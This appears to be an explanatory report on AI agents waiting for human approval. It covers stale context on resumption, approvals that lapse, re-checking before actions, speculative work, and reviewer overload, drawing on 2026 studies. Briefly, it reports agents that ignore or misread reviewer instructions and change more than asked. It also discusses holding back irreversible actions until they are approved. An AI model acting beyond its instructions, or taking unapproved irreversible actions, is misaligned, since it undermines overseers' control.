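Some agents do resume with outdated information. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on conversations about dated events, such as a medical check-up on May 6. The user returned 30 or 120 days after the event and asked how to plan the evening. The models could call a clock, and four of the five nearly always did.

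Checking the clock often didn't change the advice. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers in which these four models had the current date and their reasoning was visible. In 342, the reasoning stated that the event's date had passed, yet 120 answers treated the event as upcoming, for instance by telling the user to prepare for it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that the date had passed and then ignored this in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of its 84. One model update may be enough to remove this failure.

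Su and colleagues also found a simple remedy. The error disappeared in all five models when the program running the agent compared the dates and gave the model the result, that the event had passed. Including only the current date in the user's message reduced the errors from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. These time gaps are far longer than an approval delay, but the result probably applies to approvals too, so a program should check whether a price has expired and give the agent the answer instead of leaving it to compare two times.

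Models are worse at recognizing that a fact has changed when nobody says so directly. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 cases in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is no longer true. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for a commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 15.7% of the time.

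In the simpler cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro spotted the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but objected only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. An approval is more like the second kind of question, because a person who says "yes, go ahead" assumes the plan still makes sense.

None of these tests covers the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which probably fail less often than the models tested. However, *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value when the new one is also in their context.

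### The price of checking and of not checking

TicToc counts an unnecessary check and a missed one as equally bad, but their costs can be very different.

If the agent rereads ten files of 2,000 tokens each when it resumes, that costs about 20 cents on Fable 5.2. Running the tests again costs 30 cents at the earlier illustrative price, for a total of 50 cents. If the agent instead works from outdated information and the reviewer notices, the team pays about $17 for another ten-minute review, and the change may wait another four hours. Even ignoring the delay, checking saves money on average if there is more than about a 3% chance that something important has changed.

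At Uber, changes that were one to ten hours behind the main branch had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it, so checking after a four-hour wait seems clearly worthwhile. Checking after two minutes usually isn't. If the risk rose evenly from zero to 15% over four hours, the check would become worthwhile after about 47 minutes.

That threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. If one stale mistake in ten gets past the reviewer and costs $1,500, the average mistake costs about $165, and checking saves money once the delay exceeds roughly five minutes.

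Checking takes much less work if the agent uses Git to find which files have changed since it read them and rereads only those. Some checks are still expensive. Repeating the first hour of an experiment on the eight-GPU machine costs $24, so the agent should do it only if it has a specific reason to doubt the result.

By this estimate, a model that checks too seldom after a long pause wastes dollars, compared with cents for one that checks too often. Without timestamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models in TicToc rarely checked, so their mistakes were mostly the more expensive kind.

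### Correcting the context

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of handling a file that changes after an agent has read it. For each of 40 factual questions, they put the source documents into files and planted a false statement in them. As soon as the agent had read the false version, they restored the true one. An agent that relied on its first reading would probably answer wrongly.

| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
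|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| The agent received a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to compare the old and new text before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A program corrected the agent's context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice worked when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the notice, but in only six of the 22 cases where it did not.

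The program in the last row, Concord, records which file each piece of context came from. When the file changes, Concord replaces the old text if the edit is small. If the edit is large, it removes the old text and makes the agent reread the file. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the forced comparison, and slightly fewer than doing nothing.

It also avoids the failure that Guo and colleagues describe. Rereading a file normally adds the new version to the context and leaves the old one there, so the model has to pick the right one. When the open models they examined answered with the old value, it was because the models' attention had drifted toward the older text, and Guo and colleagues could often still detect the new value inside the model.

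Editing old context after a short pause invalidates the prompt cache for everything that follows the edit. After four hours the cache has usually expired anyway, so a good time to make these edits is when the agent resumes.

Concord's perfect score comes from 40 simple tasks in which every change went through a tool it monitored. Liu and colleagues also note that it doesn't revise plans or summaries based on the old text. If the agent wrote "banner: free shipping over $100" in its plan at 9:06, correcting the settings file in its context won't change that line. For a task only ten minutes old, the safest remedy may be to restart from the current main branch and carry over the person's answer.

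### Expiry dates and clocks

When the agent reads a fact that doesn't come from a file, the program running the agent can attach an expiry time to it. A supplier's price might stay valid for an hour and a list of public holidays for a year. Test results should expire as soon as the code changes.

Chao and colleagues built a memory system that, when new information arrives, identifies and marks the stored facts that are now outdated, so the model doesn't have to work this out while answering. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the system scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the model alone.

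*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more unusual method, feeding the elapsed time into the model's internal calculations as a number instead of writing it in the text. The multiple-choice questions described situations such as a stored result that stays valid for a set period, and the model had to choose whether to reuse or refresh it. The researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, without changing the original model.

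The model with the add-on chose the correct action 93% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 55% when it wasn't given the elapsed time, and to 33% when it was given the elapsed time from a different question. When the wrong time implied a different action, the model usually chose that action, so a faulty clock would often lead it to act wrongly.

With similar training on ordinary written timestamps, the model scored even higher, at 98.9%. Without training, it scored 37% with or without a written timestamp. As in TicToc, the timestamp helped little until the model had learned to act on it.

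Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, which they consider more transparent and reliable. A program can compare two times without error and pass the result to the agent. This is also the method that worked for Su and colleagues.

### Agents that do other work while they wait

An agent that works on other tasks during the wait has a different problem, because its context fills up with them. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 programming tasks, both without interruption and while switching repeatedly between each task and four other unfinished ones in the same conversation. Each task had its own folder, so the half-finished code was still there when the agent came back.

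Switching between tasks lowered the share of tasks solved by 11.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38%. The agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done. One agent planned to submit changes from several tasks together when it should have submitted changes from only one.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never gave outdated advice in the 84 answers Su and colleagues examined, yet it lost the most from switching, at 15 points. Noticing that time has passed and resuming an interrupted task therefore seem to be separate skills.

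Chang and colleagues recovered nearly all of the loss on the two models they tried by showing the agent only the history relevant to the current task, with a short summary of its progress. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 31.5% to 47%, about the same as without interruptions. A team can get much of this benefit by giving each task its own agent and conversation, as in the 27-task calculation.

### The person who comes back

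By 13:10 the developer may have forgotten why the agent needed the package. In *ParallelPilot*, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents, and one said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Half of the developers kept text files of decisions and results to remind themselves and to instruct the next agent.

Before the experiment with the ParallelPilot dashboard, 15 of the 16 participants said they had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions, and 14 found switching between agents mentally taxing. With the dashboard, their rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.5 to 2.7 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2. But their confidence in redirecting an agent barely changed. The sessions lasted only 20 minutes, so returning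 after four hours is probably harder than these results indicate.

The time a developer spends remembering the task adds up when the questions are small. If remembering takes five minutes and approving a download takes one, the answer costs $10 instead of $1.67 at $100 an hour. The five minutes of remembering alone cost about four times as much as the expired cache. Answering 24 such questions would take two hours and 24 minutes instead of 24 minutes, and the developer would have to put off reviewing finished changes.

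Developers can write down in advance some of what they would otherwise have to remember. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and Lee (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analyzed public discussions on Reddit. They found that developers cope with supervising agents partly by concentrating their effort on planning and by turning advice they often repeat into reusable instructions. Developers can consult a written plan four hours later, when their memory of it has faded.

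A more detailed request from the agent can help too. "Allow download of package X?" is enough for someone who has been watching, but someone returning after lunch needs to know what the task was, why the agent is asking for the package and what it will do if the answer is no. Long and colleagues also recommend making it easy to get from the summary to the code, because developers need the details to judge and redirect an agent's work.

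However, the agent wrote its request at 9:10, so the request also goes out of date. If the agent wrote that the banner would offer free shipping over $100, the developer may approve the request without learning that the threshold has changed. When the developer opens the request, the program should therefore update the summary and point out anything that has changed since the agent stopped.

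## Is the approved action still right when approval arrives?

An agent can resume with current information and still do the wrong thing if the person approved the action for a situation that no longer exists. Suppose an agent finds 20 monitors at $199 each and asks the office manager at 9:10 to approve the order. At 11:00 the seller raises the price to $229. The manager approves the $3,980 request at 13:10, but the order now costs $4,580.

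The situation can also change after the approval. An approved pull request may spend an hour in a merge queue, and an agent whose sandbox has shut down may need a few minutes to restart before it can place an order. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks that it may do something, the situation changes, and the program acts on the old result. When a person does the checking, the gap begins once the agent collects the facts for its request, which may be hours before the person reads them.

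### Buying at a price that may have changed

Payment systems for agents have explicit rules for this gap. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 to let agents pay for things on people's behalf, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is continuing the work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs a "checkout", a record of the order. The user approves the checkout by signing a "mandate" that contains its hash, a short code computed from it that almost any change to the checkout would alter. Before completing the sale, the seller has to confirm that the hash matches the checkout. The seller therefore can't use the manager's approval for monitors at $199 to complete a checkout at $229.

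The seller's signature also protects the buyer. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the shopping side of such purchases, presents signed checkouts as a way to stop the price and terms from changing partway through. But according to UCP's *Schema Reference*, a checkout expires six hours after it is created unless the seller sets another time. A four-hour approval delay fits within that limit, but a request sent at 17:00 and answered at 9:00 the next day doesn't. The monitors may also sell out before approval arrives. Amazon's instructions for selling through its Alexa+ assistant use the same six-hour default and don't require sellers to reserve stock while a checkout is open.

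AP2 also lets a person approve a purchase before the agent has found it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user signs a set of limits, such as the acceptable items, sellers and price range. The agent later signs the final checkout itself and the seller verifies that it meets the limits, so neither has to wait for the user. In the sample data, sneakers cost $199 and the limit is $200, so a price rise of $2 would block the sale. A seller who can't tell whether an order fits the limits can still require the user to come back and confirm it.

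An agent with advance approval may use it long after the user has forgotten giving it. AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish, but developers can leave the expiry time out. The sample approvals last one hour. AP2 also forbids an agent to present another advance approval until the seller has rejected the previous one, which prevents a retry from buying the same shoes twice.

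The seller can check only what the order and the limits contain. AP2's predefined limits don't include a delivery date, for instance, although developers can add their own limits. If a colleague bought 20 monitors at noon, every check at 13:10 will still pass, because the seller can't know that the office no longer needs the order.

### When GitHub cancels an approval

Code hosting services have a similar rule. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option under which GitHub records the diff (the line-by-line edits) that the reviewer approved. If the diff changes, GitHub dismisses the approval, and nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves it again. The diff can change because the author or an agent adds edits, or because a related pull request has merged into the main branch.

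GitHub strengthened these protections in 2023 to close several gaps between checking and acting. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a developer could previously merge an approved pull request with the main branch on their own computer, add unreviewed edits and upload the result. GitHub now accepts such an upload only if it exactly matches the merge that GitHub would produce. Approvals, which used to carry over between separate pull requests containing the same code, now count only for the pull request where the reviewer gave them.

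The same update made approvals lapse when the common ancestor of the two branches changes after the review, though GitHub keeps most approvals if the new ancestor brings in no new changes. But Bazarova's help page for the software company Gearset, *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline?*, describes a team that approved several pull requests, merged the first and found that GitHub had dismissed the approvals of all the others.

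That would be a serious problem for someone who reviews a day's work in one sitting. Suppose the reviewer approves 24 changes, then merges them one by one. In the worst case, every merge cancels all the remaining approvals, and renewing them after every merge would bring the total to 300 approvals, compared with 24 if the reviewer merged each change right after approving it.

An unchanged diff also doesn't guarantee that the approval is still right. In the earlier example of the invoice page that charges tax twice, GitHub can let the approval stand because it compares the agent's edits, which are exactly the ones the reviewer approved. The mistake comes from code outside those edits.

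### How many rounds of approval a wait can cause

A simple model shows how quickly lapsed approvals add up. Suppose changes that invalidate a request arrive at random, at an average of r per hour. After a wait of W hours, the request is still valid with probability e^(−rW), where e is about 2.718. If it isn't valid, the agent sends a new request and waits another W hours. Every round has the same chance of success, so the average number of rounds is one divided by that chance:

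**Average rounds = e^(rW)**

With one invalidating change every ten hours, r is 0.1.

| Wait in each round | Chance the request is still valid | Average rounds | Average total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 1.02 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 hours |
| 4 hours | 67% | 1.5 | 6 hours |
| 8 hours | 45% | 2.2 | 18 hours |
| 24 hours | 9% | 11 | 265 hours |

A day's wait for approval is six times as long as a four-hour wait, but it leads to 44 times as much total waiting. Shortening a long wait therefore reduces the total more than proportionally. Answering within 12 hours instead of 24 would cut the average total from 265 hours to 40. At ten minutes per review, the reviewer's time would cost $184 per task with a day's wait, compared with about $25 with a four-hour wait.

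The rate of one every ten hours is only an illustration. For a team that merges six changes an hour, it means one merge in 60 invalidates a given request. The earlier guess that 15% of changes become invalid during a four-hour wait implies a lower rate of about one every 25 hours, and 1.2 rounds of approval.

The model is least reliable for long waits, where its results are most alarming. It assumes that changes arrive at the same rate day and night, but most colleagues stop merging code in the evening. If invalidating changes come once every ten working hours, a 24-hour wait contains only eight working hours, and the average number of rounds falls from 11 to 2.2.

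It also assumes that every request is equally likely to be invalidated. Suppose half of all requests face an invalidating change every five hours and the other half never do, which gives the same average rate. With a one-day wait, requests then take 61 rounds on average, though half get through in one round and the rest almost never get through. The team needs to find out which requests are fragile and answer those first.

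Rounds don't have to take equally long, because a team can answer lapsed requests faster. If a lapsed request goes to the front of the queue and gets an answer within ten minutes, then with a one-day first wait it needs an average of 1.9 rounds instead of 11, and the extra waiting shrinks to about nine minutes.

Refreshing the request when the person opens it also helps, because W is then only the time it takes to read the request and carry out the action. A ten-minute review gives 1.02 rounds, even if the request sat unread all day. This works well for a price, which the program can look up in seconds, but less well when the agent needs half an hour to rewrite code, because the reviewer has to wait or come back later.

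### Fixes that nobody needs any more

Some changes end a task, so further approvals won't help. In one public project, an agent opened a pull request to fix data that wasn't saving properly. Maintainers closed it because later changes to the code had already solved the problem.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes that five coding agents proposed in public projects. Of these, 65.0% were merged, 26.1% were closed without merging and 8.9% were still open. Two of the researchers spent about 100 hours reading a random sample of 326 closed, unmerged fixes to find out why each had not been merged.

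The most common reason for closing a fix, at 22.1%, was that a different pull request had already solved the problem. Another 8.0% of the closed fixes addressed problems that had become obsolete or that maintainers no longer considered important. Together these are 30% of the closed fixes, or about 8% of all the fixes that agents proposed. A further 19% of the closed fixes had timed out through inactivity, received no review or had an unfinished review. Even if delay caused all of these failures, it would account for the loss of about 13% of agents' fixes, not counting those that were still open or needed repairs before they merged.

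Delay probably didn't cause all of the overtaken fixes. Alam and colleagues counted a fix as overtaken if a competing fix had merged "earlier or in parallel". If the competing fix merged before the agent started, a faster reviewer would have made no difference.

Comparing agents gives a hint that waiting matters. Nachuma and Zibran's median decision times, from the earlier discussion of merge conflicts, line up with how often another pull request overtook each agent's fixes:

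| Agent | Median time to a decision | Share of its fixes closed unmerged | Share of those overtaken by another pull request | Overtaken, as a share of all its fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | under 1 hour | 14.2% | 8.8% | about 1% |
| Devin | 9 hours | 54.0% | 14.0% | about 8% |
| Copilot | 13 hours | 35.8% | 31.8% | about 11% |

Delay would produce this pattern, but three agents are too few to establish it. The decision times cover all kinds of pull requests, not only fixes. The agents also work in different projects, and some projects may have more people looking at the same bugs. Devin's sample has only 50 closed fixes, and other rows in the study's breakdown by agent don't add up exactly, so the percentages are approximate.

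A broader study found much more neglect. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 agent pull requests that had failed to merge, including features and documentation as well as fixes. They attributed 228 of these (38%) to reviewer abandonment, meaning the pull requests closed without any meaningful human response, often after a long silence or through an automatic rule. Another 142 (23%) duplicated work in other pull requests. Excluding the 38 pull requests that were no longer accessible, the shares are 41% and 25%.

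Abandonment is, in a sense, an approval delay that never ends, but the records don't show whether anyone would have wanted the change on the first day. A maintainer may have glanced at it and decided it wasn't worth a reply, or a developer may have been trying out an agent without intending to merge the result. Some duplicates, such as rival attempts at the same task, were surely duplicates from the start. One maintainer did give age as a reason, commenting "Too old already superseded by more recent pushes", but the study doesn't count such cases separately.

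The two categories also overlap. Ehsani and colleagues called a pull request a duplicate only if a maintainer mentioned the other one, while Alam and colleagues traced linked bug reports to see what had solved the problem. If another change made an agent's work redundant and no maintainer mentioned it, Ehsani's team would probably have counted the work as abandoned. That may be one reason abandonment is so much more common in their results.

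Both studies use the same collection of 2025 pull requests from popular public projects, so they aren't independent. Neither covers a company team whose reviewers are paid to respond. A direct test would randomly assign finished changes to immediate review or review after four hours, then compare how many merged and how much repair they needed. If that isn't possible, researchers could check GitHub's records, which should show whether each overtaking change merged before or after the agent's request.

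### Checking again after approval

If approvals can lapse, the program that carries out an action should check the action again just before running it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that does this. The layer sits between an agent and its tools, compares each proposed action with a company's rules and the current state of its systems, and returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". A deferred action waits for a person.

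When a person approves an action, Faramesh records the approval as one more fact about the current state and evaluates the rules again before deciding whether to allow the action. Suppose a company limits refunds to $5,000 a day. At 9:10 an agent asks to refund $80, which needs a manager's agreement. Other refunds use up the limit by noon, and the manager approves the request at 13:10. Faramesh then denies the refund because the limit has been reached. This check takes almost no compute because the agent's model doesn't have to run again.

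Faramesh also ties each permit to a hash of the exact action, so approval for an $80 refund can't authorize an $800 one. A permit can have a start and end time, and a late action has to be checked against the rules again. A company can also revoke a permit before its agent uses it. If Faramesh breaks down or can't reach its rules, it blocks the action.

Fatmi tested a prototype on a single desktop computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. In 50,000 attempts to use a permit issued under outdated rules, none succeeded. One million copies of the same request led to no repeated actions. These results indicate that the mechanism works as intended, but Fatmi works for the company that makes it, and the requests were simulated. The results provide little evidence of how often a second check would catch a real mistake.

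Rules can catch only what someone has written into them. Faramesh doesn't assess whether an action is a good idea, which Fatmi leaves out of its scope. If the rules include a purchasing budget but no list of recent orders, they will allow a second order of monitors that fits the budget.

The second check should also run as close as possible to whatever might change. If Faramesh confirms the price and the agent then contacts the seller, the price can still change in between. If an invalidating change happens every ten hours on average, a four-hour gap has a 33% chance of containing one, and a ten-millisecond gap has a chance of about one in 3.6 million. The seller can close that gap by comparing the approval with its own current order, as AP2 requires. GitHub and the database with the version number in the earlier refund example can also close it, because each controls what the agent wants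 to change.

Expiry times are useful for changes that no program can detect, such as the colleague buying monitors at noon. The same model can roughly estimate how long approvals should last. If one invalidating change arrives every ten hours on average, and the team accepts a 5% chance that an approval is no longer right, approvals should last about 31 minutes. For a 1% chance, they should last about six minutes. The clock should start when the agent collected the information, because approving a four-hour-old request doesn't update the information in it. Expiry times are still crude, because they cancel approvals when nothing has changed and don't catch a price rise in the first minute.

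### Strict and loose expiry

Strict rules create more approval requests, and people complain about them. In the chat of osquery, an open-source project, one developer described approving a colleague's change and suggesting a few small edits. When the colleague made the edits, GitHub dismissed the approval and blocked the merge. The developer wanted to turn the rule off because they trusted the colleague and considered the change acceptable with or without the edits.

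OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, security advice from an open-source industry group, warns that turning this requirement off can let faulty code reach the main branch unreviewed. An attacker could also wait for approval and add malicious code just before the merge.

The osquery developer's argument is reasonable between colleagues who know each other but weaker for agents. Nine of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read failed because the agent repeatedly misunderstood or didn't follow a reviewer's instructions. An agent asked for a one-line edit may also change something else.

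Strict expiry often looks cheap. A two-minute second look at a small edit costs $3.33 of the reviewer's time, and another four-hour wait for a routine clean-up costs about $5. If an unreviewed mistake costs $1,500, the combined cost of about $8.33 is worthwhile if at least one edit in 180 hides such a mistake.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer reads the edit. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and a manager seeing the same order for the fifth time will probably click "approve" without looking. The work has then waited longer, and the record contains a new approval for something nobody examined, which is the problem strict expiry was meant to prevent.

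Some tools try to require a new approval only when it matters. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, compares the old and new versions of a change and cancels the approval only if the edits themselves differ, so moving the branch onto a newer main branch doesn't cancel it. For pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub offers a compromise in which earlier approvals remain, but someone other than the person who made the latest edits has to approve those edits. GitHub still considers dismissing old approvals safer for teams worried about someone adding unapproved code.

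When the program has to ask again, it can show only what has changed: "You approved 20 monitors at $199. They now cost $229." The manager can answer that in seconds, and is less likely to approve it out of habit than if the program repeated the whole order.

Approving a range reduces repeat requests. Suppose the manager accepts any price up to 5% above the original, and four out of five invalidating changes are price rises within that range. Invalidating changes then happen on average once every 50 hours instead of once every ten. For a one-day wait, the average number of rounds falls from 11 to 1.6, and the company could overpay by at most $199, the price of one monitor.

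A reviewer can't set a price limit on a code change, but can approve it on condition that it still passes its tests after merging with the latest main branch, or that later edits touch only certain files. These conditions can miss errors. The invoice page that charges tax twice would meet both unless a test checked the total.

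## Is there enough independent work and reviewing time to fill the wait?

A team can avoid losing output to approval delay only if its agents have other work to do while they wait and someone has time to review the results. The 27-task calculation assumes both.

### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose a shop wants to let customers leave delivery instructions. An agent has to add a database field, then the code that saves it, then a box on the order page, and so on through six steps, each building on the one before. If a person has to approve every step before the next can start, the feature takes 6 × 4.5 = 27 hours, however many agents the team has. Agents work for only three of those hours.

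Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* that even with no limit on parallel work, the total time is set by the longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path. With a four-hour approval delay on each task, six independent tasks take 4.5 hours, two chains of three take 13.5, and a single chain of six takes 27.

The rule also limits how many tasks a team can have under way at once. With a four-hour delay, the team needs 27 tasks under way to reach the maximum of six approved changes an hour. A chain supplies only one task at a time, so the team needs 27 separate chains. With five projects that each move forward one approved step at a time, the reviewer approves 1.1 changes an hour, less than a fifth of the maximum.

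### Building on unapproved steps

The agent can avoid most of the 27 hours by starting each step before anyone has approved the last one. Developers do this with stacked pull requests, where each one after the first starts from the previous one's branch instead of the main branch and shows only the edits it adds. The agent finishes all six steps in three hours. If each approval still takes four hours, the last one arrives seven hours after the agent starts.

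That assumes the reviewer accepts everything. If each step has a 20% chance of rejection, all six pass only 0.8^6 = 26% of the time. If the reviewer rejects step 2, steps 3 to 6 depend on code that is about to change, and in the worst case the agent has to rebuild all four.

Working ahead is still much faster on average. The six steps go through an average of 1.5 rejections before all are approved, and each rejection adds 4.5 hours, because the agent spends half an hour redoing the step and then waits another four hours. The stack therefore takes 7 + 1.5 × 4.5 = 13.75 hours, compared with 33.75 hours for one step at a time with the same rejection rate. The agent does about 50% more work, because it rebuilds steps that rested on a rejected one. The reviewer reads no more than they would with one step at a time, provided they start at the bottom of the stack and stop at the first rejection.

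The chance that a whole stack survives depends on what the agent asks for. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, so six in a row would pass 83% of the time. They rejected 39% of plans, so six in a row would pass only 5% of the time.

Merging a stack one pull request at a time can also make GitHub dismiss the remaining approvals, as described earlier.

### Acting on a predicted answer

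*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) automates the same idea for the much shorter waits between an agent and its tools. The method comes from processors, which guess a program's next instructions and run them early. A faster model predicts the agent's next action and starts it in advance, and the system keeps the result only if the prediction was right. The predictions were right up to 55% of the time, which cut waiting by up to 20%.

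*SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) lets an agent work several steps ahead of confirmed search results. While a slow web search runs, a faster source guesses its result, the agent uses the guess to start the next search, and the process repeats. The system checks the guesses in order as the real results arrive, and when it finds a wrong one, it discards everything built on it. The method cut total time by up to 40% on questions that take several searches to answer.

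Their formula for the largest possible saving also fits approvals:

**Share of time saved = p(1 − a) / (1 + b)**

- p is the chance that a guess is right.
- a is the time it takes to guess, as a share of the real wait.
- b is the agent's working time per step, as a share of the real wait.

An agent can guess "yes" instantly, so a is zero. Half an hour of work against a four-hour wait makes b 0.125. If p is 80%, the saving is 0.8 / 1.125, or 71%. A rejection takes longer to recover from than a wrong guess about a search, because the agent has to redo the step and ask again. But rejections lengthen the job by the same proportion whether the agent waits for approval or goes ahead on a guess, so the formula still holds. The six-step stack saves only 59% because the agent has no later step to work on during the final wait.

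The agent saves time mainly by overlapping its requests for approval. If it drafts each step during the previous wait but asks for approval only after the previous answer arrives, the six steps take 24.5 hours, barely better than 27. Several methods only draft ahead. *Speculate with Memory*, by Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), uses idle time, including waits for a user's reply, to predict what comes next. In a customer-service test, it predicted the agent's exact next action 12.7% of the time, or 19.9% when it could draw on records of earlier tasks. A reviewer's plain "yes" is much easier to predict than a customer's reply, but a list of corrections probably isn't. *IdleSpec* (2026) has the agent draft both a next step in case the current action works and a recovery plan in case it fails.

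An agent can safely discard a wrong guess only if it has changed nothing outside its own workspace. Li and colleagues therefore start an action early only if it just reads information. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) built assistants that begin work before the user finishes speaking. They sorted the assistants' tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something, and held back the second group until the user's request was complete. Processors also hold back writes to memory when they run instructions on a guess.

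Better sandboxes let agents do more work while they wait for approval. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can undo changes to files and running programs, so an agent can try those changes early, but it still excludes any effect that a sandbox can't contain. For example, an agent waiting for permission to refund $80 can draft the letter to the customer, but it can't send the money before it's approved, because a refusal four hours later won't bring the money back.

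Working ahead therefore helps least at approval gates for irreversible actions. It suits code review much better, since a rejected branch does no harm unless someone merges it. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) suggests other safeguards for actions with side effects, such as a dry run that shows what an action would do without doing it.

### Absent reviewers and overloaded reviewers

A four-hour delay can mean that the reviewer is away or has too much to read. A reviewer in meetings until 13:00 will answer in the afternoon whether three changes are waiting or ten. For a reviewer who is already reading all day, every extra change delays all the later ones.

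Queueing theory has a simple formula for the second situation. If a reviewer can handle six changes an hour and changes arrive at random, the average time from request to approval, in hours, is:

**Time to approval = 1 / (6 − arrivals per hour)**

| Changes arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
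| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.75 | 96% | 4 hours |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours |

Queues form even though the reviewer has time to spare, because changes sometimes arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to review changes that haven't arrived yet. Raising arrivals by 44%, from 4 to 5.75 an hour, lengthens the wait from half an hour to four hours. A team that starts more agents to hide a delay can therefore make it much longer. The formula holds only below six arrivals an hour.

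The formula assumes one reviewer and reviews of widely varying length. If every review took ten minutes, the delay at 5.75 arrivals an hour would be about two hours. In practice, a long queue discourages people from adding to it, so few teams stay near the bottom of the table for long.

Agents' changes may also need more than one review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot take several human reviews each. If each change needs two ten-minute reviews, a reviewer can approve three changes an hour, and a team that produces four an hour will overload the reviewer.

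A team can tell which problem it has by checking whether its reviewers ever run out of things to read. If they clear the queue every afternoon, the delay comes mostly from their schedules, and work from more agents can fill the wait. If the queue never empties, adding agents will lengthen the delay.

### What happened when firms adopted agents

The best evidence on a whole company's output comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them resolved.

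Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. This staggered difference-in-differences design gives the effect of adoption if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this condition holds because the date of adoption depends largely on how long steps such as legal and security approval take.

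The paper has gone through several revisions, and its results changed noticeably between August and November 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the November 14 version, which has a sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, also describes this sample.

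| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 718 firms, to March 2026 | 655 firms, to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, and none above 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The November estimate for resolved issues is just outside the August version's range. The newer data cover five more months, during which agents improved, and a different set of firms, so either could explain the change. In both versions, the amount of work firms finish increases much less than the amount of code they produce.

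In the November version, the time from opening a pull request to approval rose 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to start rose 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

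The waits look more like a result of overloaded reviewers than absent ones. More changes arrived, waits grew, and firms shifted labor from coding to reviewing. Labor spent on reviewing rose by an estimated 43.4%, and labor spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%. Without that shift, waits would presumably have grown more. Firms may find it hard to keep shifting people, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

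The study doesn't establish that slow approval caused the gap between code and finished work. Some of the extra pull requests were probably worth less, and the August version found that a larger share needed revisions. As Woodruff notes, firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and bug reports don't measure outages.

Chen and Stratton's model also projects that software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if reviewing continues at its present pace. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output would rise 341.4%. Five-year projections about AI are uncertain, but the gap gives firms a strong reason to speed up reviews or to stop doing them properly.

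*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, also found that much of the gain is lost before it reaches users. Commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases 30%. The paper attributes this to human bottlenecks in general, of which review is only one.

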